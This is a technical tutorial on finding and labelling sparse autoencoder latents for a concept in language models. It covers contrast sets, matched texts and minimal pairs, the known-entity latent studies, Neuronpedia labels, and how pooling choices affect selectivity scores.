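# Selecting and Labelling Sparse Autoencoder Latents for a Concept

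## What a latent is, and two ways of giving it a meaning

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. It takes one activation, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, and rebuilds it as a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary of many thousands. The units of that dictionary are the autoencoder's latents. Researchers care about latents because many seem to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a language, a topic or a single word. Researchers can also add a latent's vector to the model's activations, or remove it, and see whether the output changes.

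Training gives each latent an index number but no label, so anyone who wants the latents for a concept has to find them. One way is to run texts with and without the concept through the model and keep the latents that activate more when the concept is present. The other is to read short descriptions of latents, mostly written by language models, on sites such as Neuronpedia. How much either method establishes depends on what a latent is, which takes a little linear algebra to explain.

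### The activation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how the model then processes these vectors. They pass through the model's layers along a channel called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between token positions, MLP layers process it further, and both add their results to the stream without overwriting what is there. At the end, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, which determine how likely each token is to come next.

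A residual-stream activation is the vector at one token after one layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and a vector length of 4,096, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), so a 200-token passage yields 7,200 activations of 4,096 numbers each.

Interpreting those numbers one at a time mostly fails because individual neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the vector space. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are present at any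 token, the overlap between directions causes limited interference. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions.

### Encoding and decoding

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the two halves of the autoencoder as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a vector of $n$ numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number for each of $M$ latents, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of these to zero. The result is the code $f(x)$, and its entry $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ at that token. A latent is active where this value is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by its vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{dec}$, and sums the results to get $\hat{x}$,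 an approximation of $x$.

Two choices of $\sigma$ matter for what follows. Write $z_i$ for latent $i$'s number before $\sigma$.

- JumpReLU keeps $z_i$ unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$, which differs from latent to latent, and otherwise sets it to zero.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values of $z$ and sets all the others to zero.

Suppose two latents have $z$ values of 3.1 and 0.9, and both have a threshold of 0.5. Both are active under JumpReLU, but only the first is active under TopK with $K = 1$. Under TopK, a latent can be inactive because other latents had larger values at that token, which cannot happen under JumpReLU. Anyone counting how often a latent is active should therefore know which rule produced the zeros.

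Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term, L0, is the number of active latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. Early autoencoders used a plain ReLU (negative values become zero) and penalised the sum of the activations instead of their count. McDougall and colleagues mostly penalise the squared distance from a target count. A TopK autoencoder fixes the count by construction, but Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) note in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* that it may need an extra loss term to bring latents that never activate back into use.

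Some autoencoders subtract $b_{dec}$ from $x$ before encoding. McDougall and colleagues do this during training and then fold the subtraction into the encoder's parameters, so that users can ignore it. Other releases leave the step to the user, so *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), a comparison of public releases, applies it. Skipping the subtraction when it is required changes the activations without raising an error message.

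### What a latent responds to and what it adds

Each latent has an activation and a decoder direction, which discussions of "what a latent means" often conflate. The encoder computes the activation, a number that varies from token to token. The decoder direction is a vector, $d_i$, that is the same in every text. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls them the "latent activation" and the "latent direction".

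The encoder and decoder have separate parameters. McDougall and colleagues initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the same direction it adds, and then let the two diverge during training. Training for reconstruction keeps them related, but evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other. Knowing every text on which a latent is active would not be enough to determine how its decoder direction affects the output, because later layers process what it adds.

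The direction is what makes intervention possible. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation during a run,

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,d_i$$

with $\alpha$ chosen by the experimenter. Ablation sets the latent's contribution to zero, $x \leftarrow x - f_i(x)\,d_i$, or to some reference value $c$, in which case the update is $x \leftarrow x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$. Editing $x$ this way, instead of running the model on $\hat{x}$, preserves the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

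Ablating a latent to zero changes nothing at tokens where it was already inactive, while steering works at any token, including in texts where the latent would never activate on its own. Ferrando and colleagues also use a more drastic form of removal, editing every weight matrix that adds to the residual stream so that none of them can add anything along $d_i$. This also removes part of the contribution of any other latent whose decoder direction overlaps with $d_i$. Some overlap between latents is unavoidable because there are more latents than dimensions, so their decoder directions cannot all be at right angles.

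### From a concept to latents, and from a latent to words

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents. The hope that these latents also match concepts people have words for rests on an assumption about how models represent things, and it has to be checked case by case. McDougall and colleagues therefore use "latent" for the learned direction and "feature" for the conceptual property that a model is supposed to represent. Many papers use "feature" for both, as does Neuronpedia's guide to its site, *SAE Features*, which describes a feature as a "thing that the model knows" and so assumes that the latent matches something the model represents.

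Leask and colleagues contrast the sparse autoencoder with their own alternative, which fills its dictionary with actual activations from the model, so every entry comes with the prompt and token it was taken from. A sparse autoencoder learns its latents by gradient descent, without such a record, so they have no built-in meaning, and understanding one takes automated labelling or further experiments. Latents from autoencoders on two different models also have no inherent relation, so latent 500 in one has nothing to do with latent 500 in the other.

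The contrast route starts from the concept. A researcher collects a concept set of texts that contain or express the concept and a contrast set of texts that do not, then runs the model and autoencoder on both. A latent has an activation at every token, so the researcher usually pools the activations over each text into one number, such as their maximum or mean. A selectivity score then measures how much more the latent responds to the concept set than to the contrast set. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, looked for latents that distinguish entities a model can recall facts about from entities it cannot. They prompted the model with the names of players, films, cities and songs, and took activations only at the last token of each name, so they did not need pooling. For each latent, they computed the firing rate, which is the share of cases in which the latent is active, and subtracted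 the rate on unknown entities from the rate on known ones. They also dropped latents active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text used here as a background corpus.

The labelling route starts from the latent. A researcher runs a large corpus through the model and collects the latent's top-activating examples, the passages on which its activation is highest. A language model, the explainer, reads them and writes a label, a short description of what they have in common. Another language model, the judge, may then use the label to predict where the latent is active, and the label's score measures how good those predictions are. Once a whole autoencoder is labelled, a researcher can search the labels for a concept and find candidate latents in seconds.

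These procedures give different information about a latent. The contrast route finds latents that separate two particular collections of text, but those latents may also be active on plenty of text outside both collections. A label summarises what a latent responds to most strongly in some corpus, and the concept a researcher has in mind may appear only among its weaker activations. A latent can therefore have a high selectivity score for a concept that is missing from its label, even when both procedures are done correctly.

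### What a Neuronpedia page contains

Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes the site as a public database of what is inside models and a set of free tools for testing ideas about them. Johnny Lin created the site. Its search now covers about 50 million latents and other vectors, and each latent has its own page.

Neuronpedia has a page for latent 167487 in an autoencoder on layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B-IT, the chat version of Google's largest Gemma 3 model. The autoencoder has about 262,000 latents, and layer 40 is roughly 65% of the way through the model.

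The label is "here in different languages". The page also names the labelling method and the explainer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but gives no score for the label. On pages like this, users can also vote on a label, write their own, or request a new one from another explainer, so a latent may have several labels. Neuronpedia has three for a latent in the smaller Gemma 2 2B: "references to density in various contexts", "density of things", and "density".

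The activation density is 0.043%, which is the share of tokens on which the latent fires. The dashboard corpus for the autoencoder consists of 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, about 122 million tokens in total, from two collections of chat data. If the density refers to that corpus, the latent is active on roughly 52,000 tokens, or one in 2,300. The density depends on the corpus as well as the latent, so a collection of novels might well give a different figure.

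The page also lists the output tokens that the latent most promotes and suppresses, under the headings "positive logits" and "negative logits". Both lists come from applying the model's output matrix directly to the decoder direction, as if there were no layers in between. For this latent, the ten most promoted tokens are words for "here" in Japanese, Spanish, English, Polish, Greek and Chinese. The most suppressed are mainly colons attached to brackets, quotation marks or asterisks.

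That list doesn't confirm the label, because it comes from the decoder direction and so describes what the latent adds, not when it is active. A latent that makes "here" more likely as the next token might be active on the word "here" itself or on the word just before it, and the list doesn't show which. The label also isn't independent of the list, since under this labelling method, with Neuronpedia's settings, the explainer receives the ten most promoted tokens as well as 24 tokens of text around each activation peak.

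A latent's activations show what it responds to. A dashboard's top-activating examples are passages from the corpus with the latent's value at each token, but they cover only the extreme upper end of its range. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* warns that such examples can mislead, and gives this as the reason for the site's live test, in which a user types any text and sees the latent's activation on it. For latent 167487, obvious first inputs would be "Come here", the same request in Polish, and a sentence with "there" in place of "here". To test the latent's effect on the model's output, a steering tool adds the decoder direction during a run so that the user can compare the outputs.

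### Which autoencoders people use

Most researchers use autoencoders that somebody else trained. According to Leask and colleagues, this is because training one requires activations for hundreds of millions or even billions of tokens, and the largest autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B have almost 5 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in the model itself. The main public suites are listed below.

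| Suite | Language models | Latents per autoencoder | Activation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B parameters, base and chat versions | 16k to 1m | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 2 | 16k upwards | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope (Alibaba) | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32K to 128K | TopK, with K of 50 or 100 |
| Llama Scope (OpenMOSS, Fudan University) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K and 128K | modified TopK |

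Researchers still use older suites alongside the new ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses Llama Scope and both Gemma Scope releases. Neuronpedia also hosts an autoencoder from the company Goodfire for Llama 3.3 70B, and others that individual researchers have trained on Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

Gemma Scope 2 is the most extensive of the four. It has autoencoders at three sites (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream) in every layer of five model sizes, with more widths and sparsity levels at four chosen depths. It also includes transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team behind it now gives fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

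With a suite this size, the user has to choose a set of latents before running any text, because Gemma 3 27B has a different set for each layer, site, width and sparsity level. The chat model also has its own latents, which McDougall and colleagues made by further training the base model's autoencoders on chat data, with user prompts from public datasets and responses from the Gemma models. In Qwen-Scope, by contrast, six of the seven models have autoencoders for the base version only, so a researcher who studies the chat version of one of those models has to use the base version's latents and check that they still work.

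## Choosing the concept texts and the contrast texts

A latent's selectivity score will rise if the latent responds to any difference between the concept set and the contrast set. The researcher usually has one difference in mind, but real collections also differ in length, topic, punctuation and how common their words are.

If 90% of the concept set and 20% of the contrast set contain a question mark, a latent that is active exactly on texts with question marks will have a difference in firing rates of 0.7, whatever the concept is. A latent that detects the concept but misses some of its forms might score 0.6 and rank lower. An autoencoder with a hundred thousand latents probably has latents for many such incidental properties.

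In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B-IT 50 questions about real things and 50 about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and looked for internal quantities that separate the two. One latent was active on 88% of the invented entities and on none of the real ones. But the length of the entity token's input embedding, the vector the model looks up for a token before any layer has processed it, also separated the two groups, with 83% accuracy. This vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so its length cannot reflect any check of what the model knows about the entity, and more likely reflects how rare the token is. A latent that responds only to rare tokens could therefore look like a detector of invented entities.

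### Unrelated text and the background filter

The easiest contrast set is a random sample of web text, but it eliminates little besides latents that are active on everything. If the concept set consists of angry customer complaints, a latent that scores high against this contrast set might respond to anger, but it might equally respond to complaints, product names or short informal messages.

Random text works better as an extra filter. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, excluded latents active on more than 2% of tokens in the Pile. This limit is loose, since a latent active on 1.9% of tokens passes and would be active on about ten tokens in a 512-token passage. The latents they chose for Gemma 2 2B are active on only about 0.6% and 0.5% of tokens in FineWeb, another collection of web text. Their unknown-entity latent for Llama 3.1 8B is active on 2.6% of FineWeb tokens, so a 2% limit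 on that corpus would have excluded it.

The filter is based on the assumption that a latent active on a lot of ordinary text is not specific to the concept. That is reasonable for a rare concept but wrong for a common one, such as the past tense. The filter also discards some meaningful latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied "dense" latents, which are active very often, and found that many carry real signals. When they removed the subspace of these latents and retrained the autoencoder, few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that dense latents come from the model's activations and not from a flaw in training. For a common concept, comparing a latent's firing rate on background texts with and without the concept makes more sense than applying a fixed limit.

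### Matched texts

A matched contrast set has the same topics, lengths or formats as the concept set, so those properties can't explain why a latent separates the two. Matching is easiest to see in physics, where researchers can measure the unwanted differences exactly. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a transformer that processes light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. One latent seemed to respond to bright events with little noise. They used the AUROC to measure how well it separated these from dim, noisy events. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive example has a higher activation than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

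The AUROC was 0.91 on held-out events. It fell to 0.79 after they matched the two classes on the number of pulses, the total charge, the number of standard pulses, and two angles of the neutrino's direction. The matched variables therefore accounted for some of the separation, but not most of it. Matching raised the AUROC of a second latent from 0.69 to 0.84, so an imbalance between two sets can hide selectivity as well as inflate it.

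Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also compared bright low-noise events with dim low-noise events, and the first latent separated those too, with an AUROC of 0.82. It responds to brightness as well as low noise, so they named it "bright-clean". This makes the figure of 0.79 harder to interpret, because total charge measures brightness, and matching on it removes part of what the latent tracks. Similarly, matching angry and calm messages for exclamation marks removes one way people express anger. Before matching, the researcher has to decide which properties belong to the concept.

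Matching also doesn't control for properties that nobody thought to list, and even a fixed sentence template can introduce one. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) tried several templates for prompts about facts and found that the phrasing of some created spurious correlations. They chose one without this problem, kept four attributes per type of entity, and dropped troublesome ones such as city coordinates.

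### Minimal pairs and near neighbours

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one respect. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) uses pairs such as "The nurse" and "The nurses" to study how a model predicts "is" or "are". The two texts in a pair have practically the same topic, style and length, so a latent that separates them must respond to grammatical number or to something that always comes with it, such as a final "s".

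Minimal pairs often come from a small vocabulary, so a latent may respond to those words instead of the concept. Che and Li found that the training and test halves of an existing agreement dataset shared all 20 groups of nouns, and that 113 of the 120 test rows repeated training content. So they built 88 new groups and kept 58 of them for the final test.

Changing one word can also change several things at once. Ferrando and colleagues' examples include the film "12 Angry Men" and the non-existent "20 Angry Men". The second title is both unknown and a less predictable sequence of tokens. Similarly, "Michael Joordan" is both unknown and misspelt. Varying how the pairs differ prevents any single side effect from appearing in all of them.

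Near neighbours are texts close to the concept but outside it, such as texts about grief when the concept is anger. They help distinguish the concept from a broader category like negative emotion. Galeone and colleagues built a useful set to test an intervention against hallucination. It contains obviously invented names ("Karvistan"), plausible inventions ("the Treaty of Valmora"), well-known facts, obscure ones (the capital of Nauru) and real names that sound invented ("Vanuatu"). A latent that is active on Karvistan and Vanuatu but not on Valmora probably responds to the sound of a name. If it is active on Valmora and Nauru, it may respond to unfamiliarity, whether or not the thing exists.

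Their results include such a case, though for an attention head rather than a latent. The head's output separated invented entities from real ones perfectly, so it looked like a detector of non-existence. But it also separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which fits a detector of unfamiliarity better.

A contrast set of near neighbours can be too strict. If the concept is anger and the contrast texts are about grief, a latent for negative emotion in general will score close to zero, even if it is active on every angry text and matters to how the model processes anger. A low score against near neighbours means only that the latent is not specific to the concept.

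### Several contrasts at once

Each kind of contrast fails to rule out some explanations for a latent's score, so a researcher can use several and rank latents by their minimum score, which requires a latent to do well on all of them. A latent that scores 0.9 on three comparisons and 0.1 on a fourth averages 0.7, but its minimum is 0.1, so it ranks below one that scores 0.6 on all four.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, show that latents selected with a single comparison can fail on other datasets. In an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, they looked for latents that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected the latents on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which some passages do not contain the answer. The best ones reached about 0.8 accuracy on other SQuAD examples. When tested on four other datasets,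 the same latents did well on equations with undefined variables, unevenly on questions about celebrities and on a dataset similar to SQuAD, and badly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions at an earlier layer, but selecting on SQuAD had not picked them out. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Judging each latent by its lowest score across all five datasets would have exposed the narrow ones at the start, but this test finds a good latent only if a single latent covers every case. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder splits a complex concept like answerability across several latents. If so, the test could reject all of them.

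### The known-entity study

Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents for known and unknown entities. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompted Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete sentences about each entity's attributes, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by".

The researchers labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two of its attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They used 50% of the entities to select latents, 10% for validation, which included choosing the steering strength, and 40% for testing.

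At the last token of the name, the model has read the whole name but none of the text after it. The difference in firing rates $f$ at that token, for each latent $j$ in each layer $l$ and each entity type $t$, is what they call the separation score:

$$s^{\text{known}}_{l,j,t} = f^{\text{known}}_{l,j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j,t}$$

The score for unknown entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. After applying the Pile filter, they selected the latent with the highest minimum over the four types:

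$$\underset{l,j}{\arg\max}\ \min_t\ s_{l,j,t}$$

Scores rose through the early layers, peaked at around layer 9 in Gemma 2 2B and then levelled off. The best latents worked on all four types, so they can't be latents just for film titles or place names. Sentence structure is also unlikely to explain the scores, because the texts share templates.

Taking the minimum does not remove a confound that all four types share, and fame may be one. Well-known names occur more often in training text, so the model can predict their tokens more easily. To test whether their latents simply track this predictability, Ferrando and colleagues correlated each latent's activation with the probability the model gave the token, across FineWeb. For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent, which they called negligible.

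The correlation of 0.067 is less reassuring than it looks, because a latent that is active on only 0.6% of tokens can't correlate strongly with a quantity that varies over all of them. If we treat the latent as either on or off and assume that the token probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.35, a correlation of 0.067 means that the average token probability is about 0.3 higher where the latent is active than elsewhere. A better test would compare known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable.

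Another check used 283 songs released after August 2024, which Ferrando and colleagues give as the models' knowledge cutoff. These songs count as unknown because of their release date, so the labels don't depend on the model's answers. The table gives the share of titles on which each latent was active.

| Latent | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 76% | 55% | 53% |
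| Known-entity | 13.4% | 22% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but both Gemma unknown-entity latents were inactive on almost half the songs. Some of these misses may be due to titles the models had seen in other contexts, since new songs often reuse old titles and common phrases. All the songs are in the unknown group, so the check doesn't measure how often either latent is active on familiar titles.

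Ferrando and colleagues also steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the latents they had found in the base model. They asked it 100 test-set questions about unknown entities, and added a latent's decoder direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. The added vector was around twice as long as the residual-stream vector. With the unknown-entity latent, the model declined to answer almost every question. The known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player.

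In a control, steering with ten random latents from the same layer at the same strength had much less effect. The refusals therefore depended on the particular direction and not only on the steering strength. The control does not show that the latent has this effect at the values it normally takes.

### What later studies add

Che and Li re-examined the same two latents, 7957 at layer 13 and 11898 at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. On 800 entities from the original test split, the AUROC was 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. Both results were replicated, but the unknown-entity latent separates the sets only moderately well.

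The steering effect also held up. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering raised the share of answers in which the model declined from 33% to 79%. Che and Li used a language model to classify the answers, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had searched them for typical refusal phrases. Phrase search counted 92% of the same steered answers as refusals, so part of the original near-100% figure probably comes from the scoring method. When Che and Li set the latent to a high value within its normal range, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, a change not distinguishable from zero.

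They also collected 500 pairs of questions that refer to the same entity by a common name and a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Although the correct answer is the same for both questions, the common name increased the known-entity latent's activation and raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. The latent evidently depends on the name in the prompt as well as the entity. However, these pairs don't separate recognition from word frequency, because a common name is more frequent by definition.

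Tamoyan and colleagues labelled individual facts, rather than whole entities, as known or forgotten, because a model may correctly name a film's director but get its length wrong. Gemma 2 2B got some facts right and others wrong for 1,865 of their 3,669 entities. They applied the same separation score to the labelled facts. Latents for known facts separated the sets clearly, most strongly at layers 6 to 14, while scores for forgotten facts were lower and more variable. The entity-level latents of Ferrando and colleagues could not have captured this distinction, because their method gives all the facts about an entity the same label.

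*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the separation score to find latents for making a model forget things. Its known set includes names like "Harry Potter", and its unknown set consists of synthetic names such as "Jaime Vasquez". Ferrando and colleagues' unknown set consists of real entities that the model failed to recall. A latent that responds to made-up names could therefore score well in one study and poorly in the other, even though both use the same formula and the word "unknown".

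### Wrong labels

Even well-matched sets contain texts with the wrong label. Suppose a latent is active on a share $p$ of texts that have the concept and a share $q$ of texts that don't. If a fraction $a$ of the concept set actually lacks the concept, and a fraction $b$ of the contrast set actually has it, the observed difference in firing rates is

$$(1-a-b)(p-q)$$

If 10% of the concept texts and 10% of the contrast texts are mislabelled at random, every score shrinks by a fifth. Good latents then look weaker, but their expected ranking stays the same.

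Systematic errors are worse because they can change the ranking. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model may guess an attribute correctly without knowing the entity, or know the entity but fail on the attributes they chose. Guessing is easier for some entity types than for others. The study has six attributes for films, including genre, but only three for players, so the model has more chances to guess two correctly for an unfamiliar film. If the films it guesses correctly tend to have titles that give away their genre, a latent for such titles can rank higher than it should.

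Labels based on a model's output also depend on the threshold the researcher chooses. Tamoyan and colleagues count a fact as known if more tokens of the correct answer are among the model's 500 most likely tokens than among the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. This avoids the errors of string matching, but it counts a one-token answer ranked 400th as known, even though the model would complete the sentence with something else.

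A label can also be correct but cover too little of the concept. The unanswerable questions in BoolQ come from pairing a passage with a question from a similar example, so they are all unanswerable for the same reason, that the passage and question don't belong together. Heindrich and colleagues found that latents selected on BoolQ could do considerably worse elsewhere, as expected if the latents responded to the mismatch.

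### When a language model writes the texts

A language model can write hundreds of texts of a given length on any concept. If the model writes the concept texts but the contrast texts come from the web, the two sets differ in authorship as well as in concept, and latents for the model's writing style may get the highest scores. Having the model write both sets keeps the general style the same, but the two instructions may still lead to unintended differences in the writing.

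Ferrando and colleagues' appendix has two lists of sentences generated by a language model, one about real entities and one about invented ones, and the lists also differ in style and subject. Six of the twenty sentences about real entities begin with "Many people use", followed by a name such as Twitter or Dropbox. The sentences with invented names are mostly fantasy or science fiction, with druids in "the sacred grove of Elthalas" and a hivemind that threatens the galaxy. A latent for fantasy prose would separate these lists well without responding to whether the model knows the entity. This did not affect the selection, because Ferrando and colleagues chose their latents on the Wikidata prompts and used the sentences only as illustrations.

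One way to reduce the problem is to have the model write a text with the concept and then rewrite it without the concept, changing as little as possible. This produces approximate minimal pairs, though the rewriting can introduce other differences, such as blander wording. Testing the latent on human-written texts with and without the concept would show whether it still separates them.

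## Summarising a latent's activations over a text

Ferrando and colleagues could read each latent at a single token because the last token of a name is an obvious choice. Most concepts have no such token. An angry complaint of 200 tokens gives 200 activations per latent, and a calm message in the contrast set may give only 50, so a researcher can't compare the two lists position by position. Pooling combines a latent's activations over a text into one number, and the researcher can then compare these numbers between the two sets using a selectivity score such as Cohen's d.

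Here $a_t$ is a latent's activation at token $t$ of a text with $n$ tokens. The table shows six common summaries for three invented texts. Text 1 has the activations 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Text 2 has 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 2, 2, 2. Text 3 has 80 tokens, with a 6 at the third token and zeros elsewhere.

| Summary | Formula | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_t a_t$ | 6 | 2 | 6 |
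| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t a_t$ | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.075 |
| Sum | $\sum_t a_t$ | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Share of active tokens | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \mathbf{1}[a_t > 0]$ | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.0125 |
| Active at all | $\mathbf{1}[\max_t a_t > 0]$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value at a chosen token (here the last) | $a_n$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Text 1 has a higher maximum than text 2 but a lower mean. If the concept texts all looked like text 1 and the contrast texts like text 2, the latent would seem more active on the concept texts under the maximum and more active on the contrast texts under the mean. Under "active at all", there would be no difference between the two sets.

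### Length, stray tokens, repetition and position

For a fixed total activation, the mean falls as the text gets longer, which is why text 3 scores a tenth of text 1. The mean is reasonable for a property of the whole text, such as its language, but misleading if one word is enough to express the concept.

The sum never falls as a text gets longer, so it favours long texts. *SAE-FiRE* (2025), which predicts company earnings surprises, sums each latent over transcripts of up to 20,000 tokens. At that length, a latent with an activation of 0.1 on every fifth token would total 400, far more than a latent with one strong spike. This accumulation can be useful. *Latent Terms* (2026) uses latents as the vocabulary of a search index, and the sum did slightly but consistently better than the maximum there, probably because the maximum discards repeated weaker activations. *CASPER* (2025), a search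 model for scientific papers that doesn't use an autoencoder, takes the maximum for ordinary vocabulary and the sum for research concepts, because a paper's subject tends to recur throughout the text.

Repetition and dilution don't affect the maximum, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses it for roughly that reason. The maximum still depends on length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a high value. The latent for "here" on Neuronpedia is active on 0.043% of tokens. If those tokens occurred independently, about 0.9% of 20-token texts and 20% of 512-token texts would contain at least one. Real activations cluster, so the true gap is probably smaller, but a concept set with longer texts will still tend to have higher maxima, even for irrelevant latents. A single stray token, such as a fragment of a web address, can also determine a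 text's maximum.

"Active at all" has the same weaknesses and also ignores how strongly the latent activates. For example, the TopK autoencoder in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has 6,144 latents, of which exactly eight are active at each token. A 200-token text could therefore activate between eight and 1,600 of them at least once, and longer texts will usually activate more.

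Reading one token avoids most of these problems but makes position matter. In a typical language model, an activation reflects only the tokens up to that point. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses activations from the last token of each prompt so that the model has already processed the relevant information. However, a latent that is active on an insult in the middle of a message may be inactive by the final full stop. Reading the last token therefore finds latents for what the model still represents at the end, and can miss other concepts that the text expressed.

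### Pooling before encoding

All the formulas above pool the latent's activations after the autoencoder has encoded each token. A researcher can also average the model's own activations over the text and encode the average once. This takes less compute, but it gives different results.

The difference comes from $\sigma$, the function that sets most latents to zero. Before $\sigma$, the encoder only multiplies by a matrix and adds a bias, so the average of a latent's values $z_t$ is the same as the value it gets from the averaged activation. The two procedures therefore compute

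$$\text{encode, then pool: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \sigma(z_t) \qquad\qquad \text{pool, then encode: } \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t\right)$$

Suppose the latent has a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 and $z_t$ is $-1$ at every token where its activation was zero. In text 1, the average of $z_t$ is $(6-7)/8 = -0.125$, which is below the threshold, so the latent is inactive. In text 2, the average is $(14-1)/8 = 1.625$, close to the mean of 1.75 obtained by encoding first. Pooling first removes the single strong activation and keeps the weak, steady ones. An autoencoder trained on individual tokens may also handle an averaged activation badly, since its training data included none.

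Training on averages removes that mismatch. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, averaged the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium over each prompt and trained a TopK autoencoder on the results. For each prompt, regardless of length, 13 of the autoencoder's 256 latents are active. The autoencoder selects these once per text instead of once per token, so a latent that would have been among the strongest at one word can be left out in favour of latents that are moderately strong throughout. The resulting code also doesn't record which word made a latent active.

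Taking the maximum before encoding is riskier than averaging, because it takes the highest value of each coordinate separately and so combines values from different tokens into a vector the model may never have produced. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested pooling before and after processing for hallucination detection, using a small trained network instead of an autoencoder. The maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings when the network processed the pooled activations, but better in all twelve when it processed each token before pooling. For Llama 3.3 70B on TriviaQA, processing each token first raised the maximum's AUROC from 0.880 to 0.937, while the mean's stayed at about 0.91. The network learned its features for the task, so the gain might be smaller with an autoencoder's latents.

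Averaging activations can destroy a lot of information. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) replaced a robot-control model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions. The robot completed 314 of 480 trials when the autoencoder worked token by token, but only 13 of 480 when it worked on averages. This test is much more demanding than selecting latents, because the model has to keep running on the reconstructions. Latents computed from averages could fail it and still distinguish angry texts from calm ones.

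### What counts as active, and on what scale

Two of the summaries depend on when a latent counts as active. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) treats any activation above zero as active. This works reasonably well with JumpReLU, whose learned thresholds remove weak values, but with a plain ReLU an activation of 0.001 would count as much as one of 10.

If a researcher encodes the text before pooling and checks only whether the pooled value is above zero, it doesn't matter whether they use the maximum, mean or sum of a latent's activations. All three are positive if the latent is active anywhere in the text, and zero otherwise.

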